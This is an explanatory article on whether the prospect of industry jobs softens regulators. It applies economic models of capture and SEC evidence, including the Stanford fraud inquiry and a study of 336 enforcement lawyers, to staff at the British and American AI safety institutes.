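# Do Future Jobs Soften Regulators? The Revolving-Door Evidence and AI Safety Institute Staff

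## What the revolving door is and what AI safety institute staff decide

The revolving door is the movement of people between a government agency and the firms it oversees. For example, a bank examiner takes a job at a bank, or a drug company's chemist joins the drug regulator. Most such moves are legal, and both sides have good reasons to want them. Few people understand a complicated industry well, so an agency that recruited only from its own ranks would have few candidates. The worry is how these moves affect the agency's decisions.

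The extreme form of that worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler described it in 1971. Five years later, Sam Peltzman added politicians, who trade favourable rules for companies' campaign money and for votes, and lean toward whichever group keeps them in office. Neither account, as summarised in a research overview from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, depends on anyone changing jobs. The revolving door is one of several suspected routes to capture. In Japan, critics of nuclear power argued that regulators, whom the industry sometimes offered lucrative jobs, gave it too much influence over safety and inspection rules before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown.

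Complaints about the revolving door often combine three different charges. One is that officials soften toward a firm while still in office because they hope to work there. Another is that former officials exploit their contacts after they leave. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices filed over five years by former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, disclosing that they planned to represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving. The third is that people who arrive from industry continue to favour it. A 2015 bill in the US Congress sought to address this by requiring financial regulators to recuse themselves, or step aside, for two years from actions that would substantially benefit a former employer.

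Evidence for one of these charges is not evidence for the others. A lawyer can enforce the rules aggressively at the SEC and, a month later, help the firms it is investigating. The main subject here is softening before departure, which is the hardest of the three to observe. Former SEC staff file a notice when they come back to represent a client, but there is no such filing when staff decide not to pursue something.

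### Three ideas about what a future job does

Researchers have three competing hypotheses about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. To illustrate them, suppose a restaurant chain pays its hygiene managers twice what a city pays its restaurant inspectors.

The rent-seeking hypothesis is that officials go easy on firms to get jobs from them. For example, an inspector might see mouse droppings behind a restaurant chain's fridge, leave them out of the report, and a year later be managing hygiene for the chain. Some papers call this quid pro quo, though the two sides don't have to make a deal. Thomas Wollmann, a Chicago Booth economist who has studied patent examiners, doubts that companies call new examiners with job offers, and thinks it more likely that examiners pick up a norm of considering their career hopes when they make decisions.

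The human capital hypothesis predicts the opposite, that officials work harder or act more strictly because visible skill earns them a better job later. In this case, the inspector finds the droppings that colleagues missed and writes the most exacting reports in the city, and the chain hires the inspector for that ability. If the hypothesis is right, the prospect of an industry job improves public work, and a rule that blocks such jobs might make it worse.

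Under the regulatory schooling hypothesis, people join an agency to learn complex rules and then sell that knowledge to industry. An inspector might spend three years learning a long, badly drafted food code and leave when there is little more to learn. The inspector need not treat any kitchen more leniently or more harshly as a result. But the agency would have constant turnover and a staff with little reason to want a simpler code.

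These can all be true of the same person. Elisabeth Kempf, who studied credit analysts while at Chicago Booth, observed that an analyst might want both to help a future employer and to build a reputation. An official could be strict with ninety-nine firms and lenient with the hundredth, and would still look strict on average.

### Why a count of leavers proves nothing

News stories about the revolving door usually begin with a number of departures or a suspicious sequence of events. In 2001, for example, the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later its enforcement director, Richard H. Walker, took a job at the bank. Chicago Booth's overview treats the case as an anecdote and reports no proof of a link. The sequence would make sense if the prospect of the job had influenced the decision, but also if the inquiry had been weak and the bank had wanted a good lawyer.

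Counting more cases doesn't solve this. If 30 of the city's 100 inspectors leave for restaurant chains, any of the three hypotheses could explain it, and so could a boom in the restaurant trade that had chains hiring widely.

Comparing how the leavers and the stayers behaved is better, but the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the job offer, a problem known as selection. Suppose the 30 leavers had passed 80% of the kitchens they visited and the 70 stayers had passed 70%. The leavers may have been lenient to get hired, but the gap could also have other causes. Perhaps they worked in the business district, where the chains run newer and cleaner kitchens and also do their recruiting. Or perhaps they had been generous markers since their first week, and the chains hired inspectors whose opinions they liked. Ben Lourie, who found that stock analysts issued rosier forecasts about the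 companies that later hired them, raised this second possibility about his own results: "If your opinion isn't bullish, why would they hire you?" In neither case would an inspector have changed a decision to get a job, though an agency should still care if chains hire the generous markers, because the job market would then be rewarding leniency.

Selection can also make departing regulators look tougher than they are. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had won tougher settlements than their peers. DeHaan acknowledged that these lawyers might have picked the cases that looked easiest to win, or decided not to pursue certain companies. The researchers had no data on how the SEC chose and assigned its cases, so they could not rule out either possibility.

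A convincing study therefore needs a comparison in which the person or the job stays the same. It might compare how an official treats a future employer with how the same official treats similar firms, or follow one group of officials before and after a change in the rules on taking jobs after they leave.

### The British and American institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and researches safeguards. Its best-known work is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model before the public can use it. The models come from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs are also an obvious next employer for anyone who is good at testing models.

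Britain's AI Safety Institute was founded in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak was Prime Minister. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with a narrower remit but the same abbreviation, AISI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*, reported that the institute would stop looking at societal risks such as bias and would gain a team on criminal misuse. Meyer also thought it was turning away from the danger of AI escaping human control. That now looks wrong, because by late 2026 the institute's directors were warning the Prime Minister about this danger. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, who were then evaluating models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These specialists work for less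 than the private sector would pay them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The Biden administration announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same month of 2023. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the change as a shift of emphasis away from safety. In the second half of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence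 Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

### What the staff judge

Model evaluations have no standard procedure like a car crash test, so staff have to choose which tests to run and how long to persist when a model fails to do something dangerous. They also have to interpret the results. A model that does not complete a simulated cyberattack may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or stopped too soon. Finally, staff decide what to tell the lab, ministers and the public, and how firmly to say it. A tester could be lenient at any of these points without writing anything false, for example by running one fewer test, interpreting an ambiguous result favourably or choosing a milder adjective.

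Some of the output is visible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release work. Its advice to ministers became public on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors write that they believe, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times (2026), *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

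Timid officials do not usually write like that, but the letter is weak evidence on whether future jobs soften testers. Burnham told the same committee that he had been talking to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world also wanted governments to intervene. The passages he read out did not mention any company's model. Warning a Prime Minister about AI in general is different from telling a particular lab that its new product is unsafe, which is what might lose a tester a job offer.

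### No power to approve or block

Neither institute licenses models or can stop a release, and both test models by agreement with the labs. This was still the case in early December 2026, although there is some pressure in Britain to change it.

The clearest statement that AISI is not a regulator comes from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it found in the British framework include the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. Ministers can only appeal to the companies, as Narayan did in October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences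 against growing AI risks* (2026): "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

AISI can also lose its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that restoring the arrangement took 17 days. An institute whose access is this insecure has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs even if none of its staff wants to work for one. Anyone who finds AISI being lenient with a company would have to separate that motive from the career motive.

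The law could change under an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government tabled on 19 October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interpreted it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) described a more modest way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation still to come. Either way, the committee was still listing the missing powers a month later. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to models built abroad if it acted alone, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business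 Quarter, 2026). Burnham prefers an international agreement. One principle he has proposed for it is verification by independent experts, potentially embedded within the labs, where they would work alongside their most likely future colleagues.

Review is also voluntary in the United States, and the body that does it, CAISSI, is poorly funded. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. The gap may be wider. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, recently put AISI's funding at £80 million. At around $1.30 to the pound, CAISSI's budget would be nearer a tenth of that.

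The centre has no permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without published findings, nobody outside the centre can compare how the same tester treated different labs, which makes the revolving door harder to study.

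Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

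## How a future job could soften or sharpen a regulator

An inspector who finds mouse droppings behind a restaurant chain's fridge can report them or leave them out. Leaving them out pays when:

(rise in the chance of a job × value of the job over staying) > (chance of detection × penalty) + loss of a reputation for skill

The left side is what the chain's goodwill is worth to the inspector. It says "rise" because a favour gains the inspector nothing if the chain would have hired them anyway. The right side covers the risks. Someone may discover the omission, and even if nobody does, other employers may conclude that this inspector misses things.

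Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving to the chain is worth £100,000 more to the inspector than staying with the city, and that a clean report raises the chance of an offer from 10% to 30%. The expected gain from leniency is 0.20 × £100,000, or £20,000. There is a 5% chance that a later visit exposes the omission, and dismissal would cost the inspector £150,000, so the expected penalty is £7,500. Slight damage to the inspector's reputation costs another £4,000. The total expected cost is £11,500, so the inspector can expect to gain £8,500 by being lenient.

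Now suppose that rival chains and kitchen auditors read inspection reports closely when they recruit. A weak report then costs the inspector £15,000 in lost prospects instead of £4,000. This raises the total cost to £22,500, which is more than the £20,000 gain, so the inspector does better by being strict. With the other figures unchanged, this is true whenever the reputational loss exceeds £12,500.

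Changing the other terms can have the same effect. In the original example, leniency is no longer worthwhile if the chance of detection rises from 5% to 11%, or if a hiring slump halves the amount by which leniency raises the chance of a job. If the human capital hypothesis holds, a clean report might lower the chance of an offer. The left side would then be negative, and leniency would be a net loss even with no risk of detection.

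The inequality leaves out conscience, which would decide the choice for many inspectors. It also assumes that the chain will reward leniency.

### Why a firm would keep an unspoken promise

Brezis and Weiss (1997) reason that a firm will try to capture a regulator if the profits from lax regulation exceed the cost of capture, and that a later job paying above the going rate amounts to an implicit bribe. But by the time the regulator applies for the job, the firm has already received the lenient treatment. No court would enforce the bargain, so the firm has no obvious reason to overpay.

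*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that operates forever, a government, and a succession of experts who each serve the agency for one period and then look for work. Each new expert can see how the firm behaved before. In every period the firm wants approval for a product worth G to it. The product is unsafe with probability q, in which case it would cause damage D, which is larger than G. The government approves the product unless the expert produces evidence of danger. An expert who has such evidence can sometimes hide it, at a personal cost c, but can't invent it.

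If the firm and the agency dealt with each other only once, nothing would go wrong. The firm would hire the expert at the going rate whatever the report said, so the expert would gain nothing by hiding evidence. Repeated dealings allow a different pattern. Experts hide what they can, and the firm pays each cooperative expert a premium. If it ever fails to pay, all later experts report honestly. The firm therefore compares the salary it could save today with the approvals it would lose later, and the largest premium it can credibly promise is:

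δq(1 − η)G ÷ (1 − δqη)

Here η is the chance that the evidence cannot be hidden, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to the next period relative to this one. Capture becomes possible when the premium exceeds c.

De Chiara and Schwarz draw their diagrams with G = 20, D = 30, q = 0.5, η = 0.8 and c = 0.5. A short-sighted firm, with a δ (patience) of 0.2, can promise the expert a premium of about 0.43, which doesn't cover the expert's cost of 0.5. The premium covers that cost once δ reaches roughly 0.23, and a patient firm with a δ of 0.9 can promise about 2.8. Infrequent dealings have the same effect as a low δ, so the danger is greatest where a few firms deal with one agency year after year, as frontier labs do with the AI safety institutes.

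Brezis (2023), in *Regulating the Revolving Door of Regulators*, doubts this kind of capture, finding it peculiar that a regulator would wait until the end of a term for payment when there are more effective ways to take a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz have a good reply. Bribes are secret, so a firm could break its promise to one regulator without the next finding out, and regulators therefore have no reason to trust the promise. Appointments are public, so regulators can see whether a firm rewards people as expected, and the firm can tell a court that it wanted the person's skills. The two sides never need to discuss the arrangement, which fits Wollmann's suspicion that patent examiners simply absorb a norm. But the reply works only for firms that expect to need the agency again, so it doesn't answer Brezis's doubt in the case of a company with a single application.

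The mechanism also requires that later experts can see roughly what the firm pays, although a job title is often enough. It can break down if the truth tends to come out, for instance because an unsafe product injures people. The firm may then lose its approval and the expert may face a fine, so both gain less from hiding the truth.

A government can also stop capture by paying experts a bonus for reporting unfavourable evidence or by banning them from industry jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, which lets only experts who reported such evidence take an industry job. Using their figures, if a former expert's know-how is worth 2 to the firm, total welfare is 11 under the conditional ban, 10.95 if the government tolerates capture, and 10 under a blanket ban, which wastes all of the know-how. The ranking is sensitive to that value, and if the know-how is worth only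 1, the blanket ban is slightly better than tolerating capture.

Under the conditional ban, a firm can hire the expert only after a bad report, so it may spend less on safety in order to get a bad report. The ban also works only if reports are clearly favourable or unfavourable, and De Chiara and Schwarz concede that many are neither.

### When a future job improves regulation

In an earlier, more optimistic model, *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, Che (1995) argued that the revolving door can serve the government's interests. Part of the argument involves no misconduct. An inspector who studies refrigeration at night to impress the chains also gets better at inspecting refrigerators. The inspector may also become more aggressive to advertise that skill, as the human capital hypothesis predicts. Zheng recounts in *The revolving door* that scholars developed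 this signalling idea to explain studies that found no clear capture, or found that the revolving door made regulators more aggressive.

Che also finds, more surprisingly, that the government may do well to tolerate some collusion. Finding violations takes effort, and an official on a flat salary has little reason to make it. The chance to profit from staying silent about violations gives the official a reason to look for them.

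To see how this could help the public, suppose a city has 100 dirty kitchens (these numbers are also invented). An honest but unmotivated inspector looks behind the fridge in 10 of them and reports all 10. An inspector hoping for a bargain looks in 50. If half of the attempted bargains fail and the inspector reports those kitchens, the city learns of 25. If 90% succeed, the city learns of only 5 and would have been better off with the unmotivated inspector. At a success rate of 80%, both inspectors report 10.

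So the case for tolerance requires that effort responds strongly to the prospect of a deal and that deals often fail. It fails if the city can motivate inspectors another way, such as paying for each confirmed violation. De Chiara and Schwarz also point out that Che considered a one-off dealing. In their repeated version, a firm can build a record of rewarding silence, which would presumably make bargains more reliable and tolerance harder to defend. The signalling argument fails if employers can't tell a skilful report from a merely harsh one, or if they are hiring for contacts.

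*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) looks at public utilities, where investments outlast the terms of the regulators who oversee them. An electricity company might consider building a power station that will take 30 years to pay for itself. The regulator promises to allow prices that cover the cost. Once the station is built, the regulator could cut those prices to please voters, and the company couldn't undo its investment. A regulator in the last year of a term would lose little by breaking the promise. The company's managers can foresee this, so they decide not to build the station.

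Salant modelled managers and regulators as players in a repeated game. When both serve limited terms that coincide, a company has minimal incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the company's performance if each side bases its actions on what has happened before. A regulator who hopes to join the company has a reason to keep promises to it, even in the final year of the regulator's term.

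The benefit would vanish if the company took the higher prices and didn't build, or if it hired former regulators regardless of how they had behaved, because the job would no longer reward cooperation. The model resembles De Chiara and Schwarz's, since in both a firm rewards cooperation and everyone remembers the past. The models differ in what the regulator helps the firm do. Consumers may gain from a price that pays for a power station, but nobody outside the firm gains from a buried safety report. A researcher who saw only a generous decision followed by a job could not tell the two cases apart.

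### Making the rules worth knowing

The inspector so far could only apply the food code, but many senior officials also write the rules, which gives them another way to profit from a future job. Suppose the inspector moves to a post drafting the code. Writing a clear ten-page code would not raise the inspector's market value, because any restaurant manager could read it, but the chains would pay well for the person who wrote a 300-page code with the important exceptions buried in its annexes.

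Brezis and Cariolle, in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, call this kind of asset bureaucratic capital. It consists of inside knowledge of over-complex or badly designed rules, including their loopholes, and personal ties to the officials who stay behind. They consider it legal but unethical to build up this capital in order to sell it later. It is a more troubling version of regulatory schooling, because the official creates the difficulty as well as learning to deal with it.

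In their model a regulator puts effort into creating bureaucratic capital while in office and then sells it to an employer. The amount that maximises the regulator's lifetime income is:

H = T(τp)^(1/γ)

A unit is one piece of red tape or one personal contact. T is the number of years in office, τ is the number of years in industry afterwards, p is the yearly price of each unit, and γ measures how far institutions constrain the creation of units. If γ is 1, a regulator who serves for 5 years and then spends 10 in industry at a price of 2 will create 100 units. Doubling the price doubles the number of units.

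Firms hire former regulators to get ahead of their rivals. A bank whose former regulators are better connected than its rivals' gains business, but if all similar banks hire equally well, none gains and the money is wasted. Brezis and Cariolle add that the largest banks can afford to hire more of them, because investors expect the government to rescue these banks in a crisis and so lend to them more cheaply. In data on the 20 biggest diversified American banks, the top five accounted for 79% of the 304 people who had moved between government and those banks. That fits the prediction, although bigger banks also hire more people of every kind.

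The conclusion about waste holds only if bureaucratic capital merely shifts business from one bank to another. If former regulators also help a bank follow the rules, society gets some benefit from their hiring. The data are counts of people and years of public service, so they can't settle whether this happens, and they don't show anyone making a rule needlessly complex.

The closest thing to direct evidence in the article is an anecdote from Israel, where nearly every head of bank supervision over forty years went on to a top post in finance. Former colleagues told Brezis and Cariolle that these supervisors very often issued "unnecessary directives" and were pleasant to colleagues in order to be more employable. The colleagues were speaking from memory and guessing at motives. Unnecessary directives are easy to prevent in principle, since a reviewer with the power to strike out pointless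 clauses would leave the drafter with less to offer a future employer.

Brezis has since argued that governments should tolerate some of this. In the 2023 model, public salaries are too low to attract able people, but the chance to earn more in industry later makes up the difference. Better regulators raise economic growth and needless rules lower it, so the best amount of bureaucratic capital is above zero but below what regulators create when left to themselves. The conclusion that governments shouldn't restrict the revolving door relies heavily on the premise about salaries, because a government that could pay the market rate would attract able regulators without the needless rules.

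### What data could show

The three hypotheses lead to different expectations about officials' records:

| What to look at | Rent-seeking | Human capital | Regulatory schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Likely employers get easier treatment than similar firms | Officials are stricter with firms in general | No firm gets special treatment |
| Timing before departure | Leniency grows as a move comes closer | Strictness appears while officials are making their names | Officials leave once they know the rules, with no change in conduct |
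| Hiring boom | More leniency toward firms that are hiring | More strictness | More departures, same conduct |
| Quality of decisions | Decisions that favour a future employer turn out worse | Decisions hold up better | No change, or longer rules with no benefit |

To detect leniency toward chains that might hire an inspector, it would be better to compare them with businesses that never recruit inspectors, such as corner cafés, than with each other. Brezis and Cariolle describe a captured regulator as lenient with one firm and strict with the rest, but an inspector with no particular offer in mind might go easy on every chain that could make one. De Chiara and Schwarz also note that firms may take turns hiring each other's former regulators.

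Regulators may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to future jobs. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that public-spirited officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Records from American state utility commissions were consistent with this explanation and contradicted capture. Agrell and Gautier (2017), in *A Theory of Soft Capture*, attribute leniency to firms knowing more about themselves than their regulators do. An inspector could therefore favour one well-organised chain simply because it supplies the best paperwork.

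Timing helps to distinguish officials who are lenient by habit from those who are lenient to win a job. Habitual leniency should be the same in an official's first year as in the month before leaving, whereas leniency meant to win a job should appear when the official has that job in prospect. It need not come at the very end, however. De Chiara and Schwarz also consider an official who files two reports. They find that if only the second determines whether the official may join the firm, the firm can concentrate on capturing the first.

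Hiring booms are more revealing, because they change the value of a favour without changing the inspector's temperament, dislike of complaints or reliance on the chain's paperwork. Studies of patent examiners use this. But more jobs do not always increase the temptation to be lenient. If a boom were so strong that 90% of applicants got an offer anyway, a clean report might raise the chance only to 92%. In the first worked example, that increase would be worth £2,000 against a cost of £11,500, so leniency would no longer pay.

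Judging the quality of a regulator's decisions requires measuring what happened afterwards, such as how many of a kitchen's customers got food poisoning or what share of closures survived an appeal. Counting strict actions doesn't measure quality. A simple count of rules issued, for example, would rank the drafter of the 300-page code as the toughest regulator in the city. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) suggests that senior regulators use active rule-making and enforcement both to build bureaucratic capital and to signal competence.

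## Securities enforcement: investigated cases and a study of 336 lawyers

The evidence on the SEC comes from official inquiries into cases that went wrong and a statistical study of the lawyers who take companies to court. The study is less vivid than the inquiries but more informative, though it covers only a small part of the agency's work.

### The Stanford fraud

In February 2009 the SEC sued the financier Robert Allen Stanford over an alleged $8 billion fraud. His bank in Antigua had promised implausibly high returns on certificates of deposit, a type of savings product. Ten days later the agency added that the bank was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

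The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns* (2010) reports that SEC examiners in Fort Worth, Texas, inspected Stanford's American brokerage four times between 1997 and 2004, and each time concluded that the certificates were probably a Ponzi scheme or something similar. Over those years the suspected fraud grew from $250 million to $1.5 billion. But a separate enforcement group decided whether to investigate. It opened an inquiry in 1998, closed it after three months, and made no serious effort again until late 2005.

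Spencer Barasch, the SEC's head of enforcement in Fort Worth, took part in six decisions not to pursue Stanford. He left the agency in April 2005. Two months later he asked its ethics office whether he could represent Stanford in the SEC's inquiry, and the office refused. He did some legal work for Stanford in 2006 anyway, then asked again and got the same answer. He asked a third time in 2009, just after the SEC sued Stanford. He later told the inspector general's staff that the case was going to make lawyers all over Texas rich, and that he had hated "being on the sidelines". The SEC later disciplined Barasch and set conditions he would have to meet to practise before it again.

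The inspector general did not conclude that this was rent-seeking, although it looks like a textbook case. The office searched some 2.7 million emails from 42 current and former employees and did not find that any improper professional, social or financial relationship lay behind the reluctance to investigate. It put much of the blame on pressure to bring many cases. The former head of the Fort Worth office testified that headquarters judged regional offices heavily by how many cases they brought. Staff therefore preferred quick cases, and a suspected fraud with its records in Antigua would take longer to investigate. Officials in Washington had also told Fort Worth to bring fewer Ponzi cases and more accounting ones.

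Events after Barasch left support this explanation. The examiners held back their next referral until he was on his way out, and the enforcement staff welcomed it at first. But by September 2005 the staff had decided to close the case, and Barasch's successor had to overrule them in November. Barasch's hopes for a job can't explain why his former colleagues were still reluctant five months after he left.

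They could still have influenced his own decisions. An email search might uncover a deal or a friendship, but probably not an unspoken hope, which is all that De Chiara and Schwarz's model of capture requires. The inspector general also raised the possibility of influence from a former official. In 1998 the brokerage's outside lawyer was a former head of the SEC's Fort Worth office, who may have assured Barasch that there was nothing to find.

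The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) was readier to blame the revolving door. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* listed Stanford and the investment bank Bear Stearns among the cases in which it appeared to have caused lax oversight, according to a summary by deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*

In *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed four inspector general reports from 2009 to 2011 that raised concerns about conflicts of interest at the SEC. It found that none concluded that a former employee had broken the post-employment restrictions, although the inspector general thought Barasch appeared to have broken state bar rules. Another of the reports concerned an associate director who negotiated for a job with a high-frequency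 trading firm while her division was examining the role of such firms in a market disruption. She took appropriate steps to recuse herself, but the SEC's records were too poor to show exactly which projects she had stopped working on.

Cases like these show that an official can decline to investigate a company and then try to work for it. They can also expose weak rules and bad record-keeping. But they can't show how often job prospects change a decision, because investigators choose cases in which something has already gone wrong. The complaints that led to the Stanford inquiries, for example, arrived after the fraud had collapsed. Investigators don't look into an official who drops a weak case and later takes an ordinary job.

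### Filings and departures

Former staff who want to represent someone before the SEC have to file notices for two years after leaving. POGO counted 789 notices from 219 people for 2006 to 2010, an average of 3.6 each. GAO found 825 approved notices from 224 people over nearly the same period. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) reports almost 2,000 notices from more than 400 people for the decade from 2001.

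These numbers show that many people go through the revolving door. The 224 people in GAO's count worked for 136 organisations, but about 35% of them worked for just 16. Nine of the 16 were law firms, five were consulting firms, and only one was a financial firm.

The notices cover only former staff who appear before the SEC, and until December 2010 the agency did not routinely ask departing staff where they were going. GAO therefore searched the web for 150 former employees in relevant occupations and found out where 64 of them later worked. Law firms had hired 22, consulting firms 15, and financial firms 13, and the other 14 had gone elsewhere. The sample was not representative of all departing staff, but as in the notices, former staff seem more likely to join firms that advise regulated companies than to join the companies themselves.

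The number of departures also moves with the job market. The SEC lost 141 people in legal jobs in fiscal year 2006, compared with 51 in 2010. SEC officials attributed the fall mainly to the financial crisis and the recession. A slump like that could help test the rent-seeking hypothesis, but GAO counted departures and did not measure how the staff behaved.

### How the lawyer study works

DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tried to measure behaviour in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*. Their September 2014 manuscript details the method and regressions.

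The researchers began with a list of 865 enforcement actions over misleading company accounts. They kept those that started in 1990 or later, went to a civil court, and had usable records, which left 284 cases involving 336 SEC lawyers. They traced the lawyers' careers through legal directories, web searches and SEC notices. By July 2011, 196 of the lawyers (58%) were still at the agency, 103 (31%) had joined private law firms, and 37 (11%) had left for other employers.

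The study uses three measures of toughness:

- **Damages.** This is the money the SEC collected. The average was $5.8 million, but the median was only $84,000, and about a quarter of the observations had no damages at all.
- **Criminal proceedings.** The SEC can't bring criminal charges, but it can refer a case to the Department of Justice. About 45% of the observations involved a parallel criminal case.
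- **A charge against the chief executive.** About 54% did. Executives fight harder when they are personally accused, and they are influential people for an ambitious lawyer to antagonise.

Most cases had more than one SEC lawyer, so the unit of analysis is the "lawyer-case", one lawyer's involvement in one case, and the data contain 666 of them. In 1998, for example, the SEC sued people at Oliver Transportation, a Missouri trucking company that had invented customer orders. The court record lists four SEC lawyers, so the case takes up four rows in the data, all with the same outcomes. One of the four, William R. Baker III, later joined the law firm Latham & Watkins, and his row records that.

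The data therefore can't show which of the four was responsible for the result. A future defence lawyer and a career official who worked on a case together get the same score. The researchers adjusted their margins of error to allow for the repeated scores, but no adjustment can show who argued for what inside the team.

They also counted how many times each lawyer's new law firm appeared in the sample defending someone against the SEC, as a measure of how useful SEC experience would be to that firm. Latham & Watkins appeared six times, so Baker scored six. A lawyer who stayed at the SEC or joined a firm that never appeared scored zero.

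### Tougher outcomes, mostly for one group

Before any adjustment, the lawyers who joined the most specialised firms had the toughest records:

| The lawyer's later career | Lawyer-cases | With criminal proceedings | With the chief executive charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed, or left for something other than a law firm | 478 | 42% | 52% |
| Joined any law firm | 188 | 51% | 60% |
| Joined a firm with two or more defences in the sample | 59 | 56% | 73% |
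| Joined a firm with four or more | 33 | 63% | 82% |

Each of the last two rows is a subset of the row above it. The bottom row covers only 33 lawyer-cases, of which 27 included a charge against the chief executive. At the first row's rate, about 17 would have. Damages did not differ significantly between the groups.

The lawyers who left for law firms also tended to pursue smaller companies, and the SEC charges the chief executives of small companies more often. DeHaan and colleagues therefore used regressions to estimate the link between a lawyer's later career and the outcome while holding constant factors such as the company's size, the severity of the violation, press coverage, the size of the SEC team, and the lawyer's education and experience.

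With these controls, cases handled by the lawyers who joined law firms were no more likely than other lawyers' cases to involve criminal proceedings, a charge against the chief executive, or any damages. The only difference was that when the SEC collected damages, the amount was about 56% higher in their cases.

The clearer results concern specialised firms. According to the researchers, moving from a typical law-firm recruit to one at the 75th percentile of specialisation goes with:

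- 28% higher damages, where there were any
- a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings
- a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

The last of these results is significant only at the looser 10% level. The figure for damages may also be too high. The typical recruit's firm had one defence in the sample and the firm at the 75th percentile had two, but the regression uses the logarithm of that count. If the researchers added one before taking the logarithm, as the many zeros seem to require, going from one to two implies an increase of about 12%.

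The damages result is the least robust of the three in other ways too. It is no longer significant when the researchers rank the hiring firms by prestige instead of by SEC work, or when they replace the individual-year controls with a single before-and-after marker for the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The other two results hold under both changes. All three hold when the researchers control for the prestige of the firms on the other side.

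The researchers interpret the overall pattern as support for the human capital hypothesis, but ability could also produce it. The best lawyers may win the toughest outcomes and get the best job offers, even if the prospect of a job doesn't change how they work. The researchers reply that if ability were the whole explanation, lawyers who left for any law firm should look tougher, but the effect is concentrated among those who joined specialist firms. The results also held when they added each lawyer's estimated probability of leaving to the regressions.

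The reply is only partly convincing, because specialist firms may be better at spotting able SEC lawyers, or more willing to pay for them. In the bottom row of the table, 42% of the lawyer-cases involved a graduate of an elite law school, compared with 17% in the top row. The researchers control for this, but a degree is a crude measure of talent. The distinction matters for a rule that restricts later jobs, although the researchers say it may not matter for policy because the lawyers were tough either way. If the prospect of those jobs motivated the lawyers' effort, the rule would reduce it. If the firms were hiring people who were already good, the rule might instead change who joins the agency and how long they stay.

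### Where signs of leniency appear

The researchers also looked at situations where a future job should matter most, and in two of them they found what they consider some evidence of rent-seeking.

SEC lawyers in Washington are closest to senior officials and have the most outside offers. Elsewhere, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more likely to have had criminal proceedings in their cases. This link disappears in Washington, where the coefficient for specialisation in general (0.888) and the coefficient for the Washington difference (−0.929) nearly cancel out. Washington lawyers who later joined specialist firms therefore appear about as tough on this measure as Washington colleagues who did not, which does not show that they favoured anyone. Damages and charges against chief executives showed no such difference.

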